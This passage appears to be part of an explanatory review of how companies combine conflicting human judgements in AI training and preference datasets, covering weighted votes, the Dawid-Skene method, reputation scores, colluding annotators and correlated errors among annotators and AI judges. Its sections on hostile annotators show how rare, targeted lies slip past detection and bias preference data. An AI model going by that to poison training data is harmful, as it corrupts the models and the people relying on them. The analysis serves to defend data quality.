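Disagreement alone can be a poor guide to which items need more labels, though, because annotators can agree on a wrong answer. At 60% accuracy, three annotators who agree are still wrong 23% of the time. Sheng and colleagues found that always sending the most evenly split items back for more labels eventually did worse than sharing the labels out equally, because the same few items kept being selected and those on which everyone had made the same mistake were never revisited. A better rule used both how uncertain the votes were, given their number, and how uncertain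 a trained model was about the item. At 60% annotator accuracy, it raised the average accuracy of the resulting classifiers from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Other methods collect labels for an item until the estimated chance that its final label is right passes a threshold. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) does this for images. With simulated annotators, the same budget covered about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another.

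*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) studied about a million answers from a professional annotation platform. Workers looked at objects cut out of street scenes and answered questions such as whether the object was a human being. Five to twelve people answered each question. On average, 4.2% of answers disagreed with the majority. The researchers trained a model to predict these disagreements from the worker's record and the difficulty of the image. In a simulation, they then cancelled planned judgements that seemed likely to end up in the minority, but only after at least three people had answered and few had disagreed.

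According to the paper's summary, this removed over 35% of the repeated judgements while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. In the detailed results, however, the 99.9% figure goes with a reduction of 22%, while a reduction of 35% gives an F1 score (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.997. Either way, most of the removed judgements had made almost no difference to the result.

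However, quality here is measured against the original majority vote, which may be wrong. If most annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the method would learn to cancel the judgements of the few who understand it. Liao and colleagues accept that dissenting answers can be informative. Their saving also came from a process that collected five or more judgements per question, and a process that collects only three has fewer to cut.

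### How many judgements preference datasets collect

Over a series of published datasets, NVIDIA has moved towards having several people judge the same item. The original *HelpSteer* (2023) had about 200 annotators and collected one set of ratings for each answer, although at least two people reviewed each set afterwards.

For *HelpSteer2*, the successor to HelpSteer, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate answers on a five-point scale. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each answer had 3.41 annotators on average. The researchers switched to several annotators per answer because early trials suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training.

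In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used three to five annotators for each of more than 40,000 comparisons, drawing on over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart.

Such projects discard many of the annotations they pay for. NVIDIA and its supplier, Scale AI, excluded about half of the annotations collected for HelpSteer2. This filtering also makes the published agreement figures overstate how well the annotators agreed. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three who agree most will always produce perfect agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a six-point scale, which weakens the effect, but its agreement score of 0.89 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) still covers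 only the judgements kept after filtering.

It is also unclear how much the extra judgements improved the models. The same language model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training as a reward model on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, better answers and clearer instructions, so the extra judgements may explain only part of the difference.

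The number of judgements per comparison varies between datasets. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four judgements of each, two by experts and two by crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, but picked one of the four judgements at random for each comparison to "simulate typical RLHF data collection", which suggests that the researchers regard single judgements as normal. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, supplies 574 training comparisons with majority labels and 2,096 with one judgement each.

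| Dataset | Judgements per item |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 1 |
| *HelpSteer* | 1, plus at least two reviews |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 (average 3.41) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5, of which 3 are kept |
| MultiPref | 4 |
| EmoPrefer-Data, used in *MER 2026* | Several, combined by majority vote |
| EmoPrefer-Data-V2, used in *MER 2026* | 1 |

Datasets for testing reward models also vary in how many people judge each item. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists some that use the majority label from several people and others that rely on one person. For its test set, the emotion competition collected three judgements of each of 1,000 comparisons and kept only the roughly 380 on which the annotators reached a consensus. Discarding the rest makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the hard cases, so a model may score better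 on such a test than it would on ordinary items.

Companies reveal much less about the data behind their own chatbots. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons, but Wang, Dong and colleagues complain that most developers give too little detail about such data for outsiders to learn from it.

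## How are conflicting judgements combined, and can this expose a bad annotator?

A majority vote counts everyone equally, so it can be less accurate than the best annotator, as in the earlier example of three annotators who are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. A company can instead give more weight to better annotators' votes, and low weights also indicate which annotators are judging badly.

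### How much each vote should count

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes, annotators err independently, and each is right with a known probability p. The most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the larger total. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, trace this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

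| Annotator's accuracy | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.20 |

An annotator who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are each right 60% of the time. If the first picks answer A and the other two pick B, the odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. A majority vote would choose B, and in such cases it would be wrong 80% of the time. It takes six annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh one with 90%.

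If three annotators are 65%, 80% and 95% accurate, the best annotator's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches that annotator's judgement and is right 95% of the time. If they are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate, the two weaker annotators together slightly outweigh the best one (2.23 to 2.20), so an ordinary majority vote is the best rule.

When there are only two possible answers, A and B, an annotator who is wrong 90% of the time gets a negative weight, so a vote for A counts as evidence for B. Once identified, this annotator is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. With five possible labels, the annotator is less informative, because learning that one label is probably wrong still leaves four. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* describes a rule for such cases that divides an identified liar's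 vote equally among the labels the liar did not choose.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

A company that knew how often each annotator was right would usually have to know the right answers already. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, in which the people recording a patient's condition make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Researchers still use their method. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, applied it in these steps:

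1. Guess the correct label of every item from the annotators' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each annotator's error rates.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose five people judge many comparisons. Two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, but the company doesn't know this. It starts with a majority vote, which is right on 87.7% of comparisons.

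| Round | Estimated accuracy of the two better annotators | Estimated accuracy of the other three | Labels that are right after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 86% | 68% | 92.7% |
| Second | 91% | 63% | 92.7% |

The first accuracy estimates are poor because the company compares each annotator with a majority that is sometimes wrong. They still give the two better annotators enough weight to outvote the other three when the two agree. This corrects many of the labels that the majority got wrong, and the corrected labels then give better estimates of accuracy.

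Dawid and Skene's full method differs from this simplified version in two ways. It keeps a probability for each possible label instead of choosing one outright, and it gives each annotator an error table instead of a single accuracy. The table records how often the annotator gives each answer for each true label. Here is an invented one for someone who clicks "offensive" nine times in ten without reading:

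| True label | Answers "offensive" | Answers "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 90% | 10% |
| Fine | 90% | 10% |

The two rows are identical, so this annotator's answers carry no information about whether a tweet is offensive, and the method gives them a weight of zero. If 90% of the tweets are offensive, the annotator is still right 82% of the time and looks competent.

Error tables need a lot of data. A table for two labels has two independent numbers to estimate, while one for a five-point scale has 20. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes simpler versions that use one number per annotator, and others that also account for each item's difficulty.

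Results on real data are mixed. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), compared majority voting with a method of the Dawid–Skene type. On pictures of two kinds of bird, the Dawid–Skene method raised accuracy from 75.9% to 89.8%. Some annotators of these pictures were mostly wrong, which majority voting can't make use of. But on one set of judgements about whether documents were relevant to a topic, the method was only 64.7% accurate, compared with 74.1% for majority voting.

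### When the method settles on the wrong solution

The method improves its solution slightly each round, so it can stop at one that is better than all similar solutions but worse than a quite different one. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore stress the choice of starting point.

A second difficulty remains however well the program searches. The method learns about accuracy from how often people agree, and two annotators with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ who err independently agree with probability

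$$p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Three annotators who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree in pairs on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, and so do three who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The votes alone therefore can't distinguish the good group from the bad one. To choose between them, the method needs an assumption, usually that annotators are right more often than not on average. At least three annotators must also do better or worse than guessing.

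Starting from a majority vote assumes that the majority is usually right, and hostile annotators can exploit this. Suppose three honest people and four liars judge every item, and the liars always give the wrong answer. The majority is wrong every time, so the first round rates the liars as perfect and the honest annotators as always wrong. Later rounds don't change these ratings. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that both majority voting and the iterative method get every label wrong in such a case.

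Known answers can prevent the reversal. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers with Dawid and Skene's method, starting from 400 labels that people had checked. The method needed known answers of some kind because two annotators give only one set of agreements, too little to determine both error tables.

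The method also assumes that annotators err independently, given an item's true label. If several people make the same mistake for the same reason, the method counts their agreement as evidence of skill.

### Annotators with no fixed error rate

An error table describes an annotator's average behaviour, which works well when someone judges carefully at first and then starts guessing. Someone who is 90% accurate on the first 50 items and guesses on the next 950 is right about 52% of the time overall, so the method rightly gives the guesses almost no weight.

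Weighting works badly against an annotator who is honest on most items and lies on a few, because the honest answers earn a high weight that also applies to the lies. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing* describes and models a "crafty" adversary who answers easy items correctly and lies on harder ones, but its experiments cover only simple adversaries who lie whenever they know the answer.

Jagabathula and colleagues tried to avoid assuming any particular pattern of lying. Their 2014 method, developed further in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), penalises annotators for disagreement, turns the penalties into a reputation score, and removes the annotators with the worst scores before combining the votes.

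The method ignores items on which all annotators agree. On each contested item, it assigns one penalty point to each side. In the simpler version, the annotators on a side split their point equally. If four annotators choose A and one chooses B, the four get a quarter of a point each and the dissenter gets a whole point. An annotator's score is their average penalty over all their contested items, so annotators who are often alone in their answer score worse.

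Liars who cooperate can defeat this version. If three honest annotators and four liars judge every item, each honest annotator gets a penalty of a third of a point per item and each liar gets a quarter, so the company would remove the honest ones.

The stricter version gives each side's whole point on an item to one person on that side. A program picks these people so that the points are spread as evenly as possible over the workforce, and then adds up each person's total. Suppose 20 honest annotators divide 100 items among themselves so that three judge each one, while the same four liars judge all 100. Each side has 100 points to share, so each honest annotator gets five and each liar gets 25. The stricter score exposes the liars even though they had a majority on every item, because they were a minority of the workforce.

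### What reputation scores guarantee

When no one is hostile and annotators are right more often than wrong on average, the simpler score ranks them correctly in expectation: the less accurate the annotator, the higher the penalty. When some annotators give the same answer to everything, the honest ones can expect lower penalties only if

$$q\mu > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where q is the honest share of the workforce and μ is the honest annotators' average accuracy. If honest annotators are right 80% of the time, they must make up more than 62.5% of the workforce. The required share rises if the constant answer is usually correct, as when someone labels every scan "benign" and most of them are.

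Removing everyone who always gives the same answer would be simpler but unfair. In one dataset, about 30% of workers did this. But 83% of the documents were relevant, so a perfect annotator who saw only five would answer "relevant" to all five 39% of the time.

Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only the votes can fully protect the labels. Suppose only three annotators, all honest, have judged 200 items on an obscure subject. Three liars who can see those votes and choose which items to judge could then give the opposite answer every time. The votes would not reveal which three are honest, and in the worst case at least 100 of the 200 labels would be wrong. The stricter score keeps the number of wrong labels within a fixed multiple of this minimum, but only under idealised conditions, such as honest annotators never making mistakes.

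The researchers tested the scores on five sets of real crowdsourced labels. The table shows the percentage of correct labels before and after they used the stricter score to remove up to ten people. "Dawid–Skene" here means the version for two labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Majority vote after removals | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
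| Which of two events came first | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Relevance of documents, smaller set | 74.3 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Relevance of documents, larger set | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 71.7 |

On the smaller set of documents, removing two of 68 workers raised the majority vote's accuracy by six points. But these figures are too favourable, because each is the best result from trials that removed between one and ten people. The researchers could identify the best result only by knowing the right answers. A company without those answers would have to guess how many people to remove. Averaged over the different numbers removed, the stricter score matched or improved the original accuracy in 70% of cases.

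The people it removed were mostly of three kinds. Some gave nearly everything the same label, some gave answers unrelated to the truth, and some were accurate on one label but not the other, such as workers who recognised positive tweets but misjudged negative ones. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the third group may have been honest people with unusual views. The study did not identify anyone who had lied about selected items.

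Removing liars can increase errors. In a simulation from the 2014 paper, some annotators were always wrong and had judged many items. Removing the 15% of annotators with the worst scores reduced a majority vote's errors by 16% but increased those of the Dawid–Skene type of method by 49%. That method was already correcting for the liars' reversed answers and using them as evidence. The removals discarded this evidence, and about 40% of the annotators removed were honest.

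### Colluding liars and honest minorities

Kleindessner and Awasthi allow almost half of the annotators to behave in any way, including colluding perfectly. Of n annotators, at least n/2 + 2 must be ordinary, meaning that each has a fixed error rate below one half and errs independently of everyone else. In a workforce of 40, at least 22 must be ordinary and up to 18 can behave in any way, but the company doesn't need to know who is in which group.

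Kleindessner and Awasthi's method also starts from how often each pair of annotators agrees. If two people tend to err on the same items, they agree more often than their separate error rates would predict. An ordinary annotator doesn't have this excess agreement with anyone. The method looks for a group of at least n/2 + 2 ordinary annotators, where n is the total number of annotators, and Kleindessner and Awasthi proved that only one set of error rates is consistent with such a group. When exactly half of the annotators are ordinary, they found a case in which two opposite solutions fit the same votes, with a different half of the annotators reliable in each.

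The guarantee is for the worst case, and halving its margin of error requires agreement rates that are 16 times as precise, which takes about 256 times as many shared items. The method also can't detect a lone liar among ordinary annotators, because it detects colluders by the errors they share and a lone liar shares none. However carefully this person picks the items to lie about, their agreement with each colleague looks like that of an honest annotator with a slightly higher error rate.

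If good annotators are in the minority, votes alone are not enough, but a few verified answers can be. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied a setting in which each annotator judges r items chosen at random, each with two possible answers. A share α of the annotators are good and err independently with probability p, while the rest may do anything. Almost all the true answers can be recovered if

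$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If each annotator judges ten items and the good ones never make mistakes, it is enough for slightly more than one annotator in 1,024 to be good. If the good ones make mistakes 20% of the time, about one in 110 is enough.

The number 1,024 is the number of possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no items (2¹⁰). If more than one person in 1,024 answers all ten correctly, the correct set must appear more often than it would if everyone guessed. The hostile majority can make other sets common too, but not all of them, so the method can rule some out for every group of ten items. Very few overall solutions remain, and the verified answers show which one is right. The number of verified answers required does not grow with the dataset.

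The proof, however, needs more than nʳ annotators for n items, where r is the number of judgements per person. For 1,000 items and ten judgements per person, that is more than 10³⁰ people. With two judgements per person, it is more than a million, and then more than a quarter of them must be good. The result therefore shows what information votes contain, but a labelling company could not get its full guarantee in practice. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) takes a related approach in which the program gradually discards suspicious annotators. It may discard some good ones by mistake, as long as it discards a larger proportion of the hostile ones.

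Meister and Valiant's method recovers the views of whichever group supplied the verified answers. They suggest using it to find out what students think from a survey that does not record who is a student. A company could similarly recover the judgements of people who understand a dialect from a crowd in which most people don't. Like any test that relies on known answers, the method fails if the person who verifies them shares the crowd's prejudice.

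### Reliability estimates in preference training

Researchers have begun to build such estimates into the training of chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reviews several methods that add a reliability number for each annotator to the model of preferences. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this number, written here as $\rho$, multiplies the difference in score:

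$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\rho\,(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 above B, an annotator with ρ = 1 picks A 73% of the time and one with ρ = 2 picks A 88% of the time. An annotator with ρ = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ρ picks the lower-scoring option more often. Training estimates the scores and the reliabilities together, so an unreliable annotator's choices change the scores less. According to the review, using one fixed ρ per annotator for all contexts is a limitation. It would miss someone who is reliable about cooking but dishonest about politics.

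In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference comparisons. Each annotator has an error table covering three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. They replaced the majority's labels with the estimated ones and gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. They tested this with DPO and two related methods, none of which uses a reward model.

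They used two open models and two datasets, and their method improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, though many of the gains were small. With DPO on MultiPref, which has four judgements per comparison, one model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. When they left out the reliability estimates but kept the extra weight for agreement, the first model scored only 42.5%, so the estimates seem to matter.

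Part of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful comparisons. The method classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote. Dropping the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about gave a smaller improvement, to 45.2%.

The reliability scores are a poor basis for accusing anyone. MultiPref's 227 annotators had an average score of 0.646, on a scale where random guessing among the three answers gives about 0.33. Some scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators. The researchers used each judgement's position in the list in place of a name, so each of their six "annotators" may be a mixture of many people, and the improvements on that dataset cannot be attributed to identifying unreliable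 individuals. The researchers also did not test the method against malicious annotators.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging annotators by their consistency instead, for example by whether they give the same answer at different times and when the question is framed differently. Inconsistent annotators would then count for less in the reward model's training. This could reduce the influence of people who guess or have no real opinion, but not that of a saboteur with a settled aim, whose answers would be consistent.

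### Why rare, targeted lies are hard to see

Comparing votes is a good way to expose annotators who guess, always give the same answer or consistently reverse their labels, because these habits affect hundreds of items and become clearer with each extra item. Someone who lies only about a chosen subject leaves very little evidence.

Suppose an annotator judges 2,000 comparisons, always lies on the 20 about a particular medicine, and is right on 90% of the rest. Their overall accuracy falls to 89.1%. Even if the company could check every judgement against the right answer, about 9% of honest annotators with the same skill would score that low by chance. The weight of this person's vote falls only from 2.20 to 2.10, so each lie counts almost as much as an honest judgement.

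A separate error table for each subject would make the lies obvious, because an honest annotator with independent errors would practically never get all 20 wrong. But the company would have to divide the items by whatever triggers the lies, which it can't do if it doesn't know the trigger. Subjects with few comparisons also produce false alarms. An honest annotator gets five out of five comparisons wrong once in 100,000, so with 200 annotators and 1,000 subjects the company should expect about two such cases by chance. An honest person who has misunderstood a subject would also look the same as a liar, so someone would still have to read the answers.

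The theoretical guarantees don't rule out these lies either. Meister and Valiant guarantee that all but a small share of the answers will be right. If that share is 1%, every answer about the medicine could be wrong, since those 20 comparisons are 1% of the 2,000.

A majority vote can still limit the damage from a liar the company fails to identify, because a single liar can win the vote only if an honest annotator also gets the item wrong. But if the liar and an accomplice judge the same items in a panel of three, they can always outvote the honest annotator, whose reputation score then falls for disagreeing with them.

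## When does a majority of annotators give the wrong answer?

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most of the annotators avoid it. But annotators may make the same mistake because they share a prejudice, follow the same bad instruction, copy each other or ask the same chatbot. Their errors are then correlated, and three votes provide less evidence than three independent judgements would.

### How many judgements a panel is worth

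The correlation between two annotators' errors, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the annotators always err together. If two annotators are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items. This rises to 8.8% if ρ = 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from a 1965 textbook on surveys to convert a panel of n annotators into an equivalent number of independent ones:

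$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Averaging n independent judgements divides their variance by n. If every pair of judgements has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger, the same as for a panel of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators.

| Annotators | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 |
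|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.3, five annotators count as about 2.3, and no number of them counts as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

The effective number shows how far to trust an average, such as the share of comparisons that one chatbot wins. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built ten AI judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts, and had them judge sets of 100 pairs of answers. They found a statistically significant difference between the better and worse answers in 79% of the sets when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one piece of evidence.

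But as Hossain and colleagues point out, the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. That depends on why the errors are correlated. For example, two workforces could both have annotators who are 80% accurate, with ρ = 0.3. In one, everybody repeats a single colleague's answer on 30% of the items and judges the rest independently. In the other, nobody copies, but three items in 13 are misleading, and annotators get those wrong 60% of the time and the others 8% of the time.

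| Panel | Independent errors | Copying | Misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three | 89.6% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| Five | 94.2% | 89.9% | 83.9% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 94% | 76.9% |

When annotators copy, a large panel is as accurate as five independent annotators, although the formula gives an equivalent of at most 3.3. A large panel does worse than one person if some items are misleading, because it gets all of those items wrong. A company that knows only ρ therefore can't tell whether hiring more annotators will help.

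### A shared prejudice or a misleading instruction

An item is misleading when most of the available annotators would misjudge it. For example, most of them may mistake a harmless tweet in African American English for abuse. Hiring more people from the same pool then makes the majority label more likely to reflect that prejudice.

A bad instruction can lead annotators who have nothing else in common to make the same mistake. Suppose the guidelines say that a more detailed answer is always more helpful. Careful annotators will then choose the more detailed answer even when the extra detail is wrong, and five of their votes will be no more reliable than one. An annotator who skipped the guidelines may be the only one to choose correctly, and will get a worse reputation score for disagreeing with the majority. To find such a mistake, the company could give a second group different instructions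 for the same items and see whether the answers change.

Measuring how strongly people's errors are correlated is difficult because it requires knowing the right answers. Kohli used sentence puzzles that 100 people had each answered, and estimated that ten human judgements count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the type of puzzle. By the formula, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16.

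These figures probably understate the problem. Kohli drew the ten answers at random from the pooled responses, as if annotators were interchangeable, so the estimate misses errors that particular people share. Kohli also treated the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most of them made did not count as an error.

### Colluding workers and duplicate accounts

Some annotators share answers to be paid for work they haven't done. In *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) obtained product ratings from 123 people. Of these, 36 had admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. Colluders are overrepresented in the sample, so it doesn't show how common collusion is. Their ratings were similar but not identical, presumably to avoid detection.

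The colluders wanted the money and had no interest in the products, but they could still distort the results. On one item, two independent raters gave 2 and 3 out of 10, while three colluders all gave 5. The average is 3.3 if the colluders count as one person and 4.0 if they count as three.

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) note in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that the two colluders who outvote an honest annotator in a panel of three may be one person with two accounts. If one of 40 annotators secretly runs five accounts, the company appears to have 44 annotators, and a random panel of three includes at least two of this person's accounts on 3% of items. Those items get this person's label, whether it is a lie or an honest mistake.

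In a short 2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found a possible sign of coordination. Of the 49 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 40.8% had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Related addresses don't prove collusion, because honest people can share a network or a VPN.

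Shared mistakes are better evidence of collusion than high agreement, since two experts will also agree most of the time. Two independent annotators who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items should both be wrong on about two items in 200. If one copies every answer from the other, they will both be wrong on about 20. If one copies only a tenth of the answers, they will share about four mistakes, but roughly one independent pair in seven would share at least that many by chance.

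Song and colleagues built a statistical method around such comparisons. It jointly estimates the correct labels, the annotators' accuracy and how likely each pair of annotators is to be colluding. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues looked for pairs whose ratings departed from the average in the same way, but acknowledged that this may flag two honest people with similar tastes.

A company can also reduce the influence of colluders without identifying them. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated colluders to real datasets until malicious workers supplied half of all labels. A weighted vote withstood them better than an ordinary majority vote. However, the weighting corrects for differences in how likely each label was to be collected, and the simulated colluders answered every item, so colluders who answered only a few might be harder to outweigh.

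### Annotators who ask the same chatbot

People who have never met can make the same mistake if they look up the answer in the same place. *Reliable aggregation of boolean crowdsourced tasks* (de Alfaro, Polychronopoulos and Shavlovsky, 2015) gives the example of finding a restaurant's phone number. Most workers will check the same few websites, so if one is wrong, several workers may give the same wrong answer. Chatbots have since become a common source for almost any question.

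The first estimates suggested that AI use was common in online work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, collected 46 summaries of medical abstracts from Mechanical Turk workers and estimated that AI had helped to write 33% to 46% of them. Later that year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated about 30% for the same task on Prolific. Telling workers not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy, reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

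These figures are weak evidence about other work, because summarising is an unusually tempting task to give to a chatbot. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them with 712,930 pieces of work from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the work, and this share did not rise detectably over the period. About two-thirds of the workers had used it for this work at least once, but 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

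The true rate may be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so the problem extends beyond writing tasks.

Other studies found much more AI use on some platforms. In their basic survey, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. In *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, workers on Mechanical Turk also reported using AI much more often than workers on Prolific and Clickworker.

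The effect on a majority vote depends heavily on the share of annotators who use AI. If three annotators are chosen at random and those who use AI all copy the same chatbot, the chatbot's answer wins whenever at least two of the three use it.

| Where and when | Estimated AI use | Panels of three that the chatbot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, many kinds of study, 2022–2026 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Prolific, survey about drones, 2025 | 8% | 1.8% |
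| Prolific, summaries, 2023 | About 30% | About 22% |
| Mechanical Turk, survey about drones, 2025 | 83.7% | 93% |

The last column is only an illustration, because not everyone uses the same chatbot or copies its answer every time. None of these studies covered people who train AI for a living. OpenAI contractors lost jobs over AI use in 2026, but no comparable estimate exists for them.

Answers written with AI resemble each other. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist, and most chose people such as relatives, friends and entertainers.

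Consulting a chatbot can make a panel's majority less accurate even when it makes each annotator more accurate. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on their own and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If five people work independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. If all five copy the chatbot, their majority is right only 90% of the time. In the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that appeared to come from AI similarly kept more of the essential keywords (40.1% compared with 31.2%) but were much more alike.

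Sometimes the company itself shows annotators a chatbot's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five people label each of 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19. When annotators worked unaided, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested got at least three of the five votes. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. The share that got all five votes rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

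GPT-4's suggestions did not save time, but they changed the results. The majority of annotators found four quotations in which people said they had based a decision about vaccination on data when working without the suggestions, and 19 when working with them. GPT-4's labels also appeared much more accurate when the researchers graded them against the labels it had influenced. A company that treats high agreement as a sign of quality would have regarded these changes as an improvement.

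### Do AI judges add independence?

Developers can also use AI models openly as additional judges, or in place of some of the human ones. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is less diverse than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

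Hossain and colleagues found the same among recent models. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three count as 1.4 independent judges. The ten judges built from smaller models were less accurate, but they counted as roughly 3.5 because the correlation between their errors was only about 0.2.

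When models make errors this similar, their majority vote may be less accurate than the best model alone. The next table combines Kohli's results for nine models with those for 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
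| Which of two explanations is more plausible | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Questions about Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law. The vote failed because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. In Kohli's first dataset, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items.

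Weighting the votes with Dawid and Skene's method made little difference. To use only the best model instead, a company would need known answers to identify it. The best model differed between Kohli's two sentence datasets.

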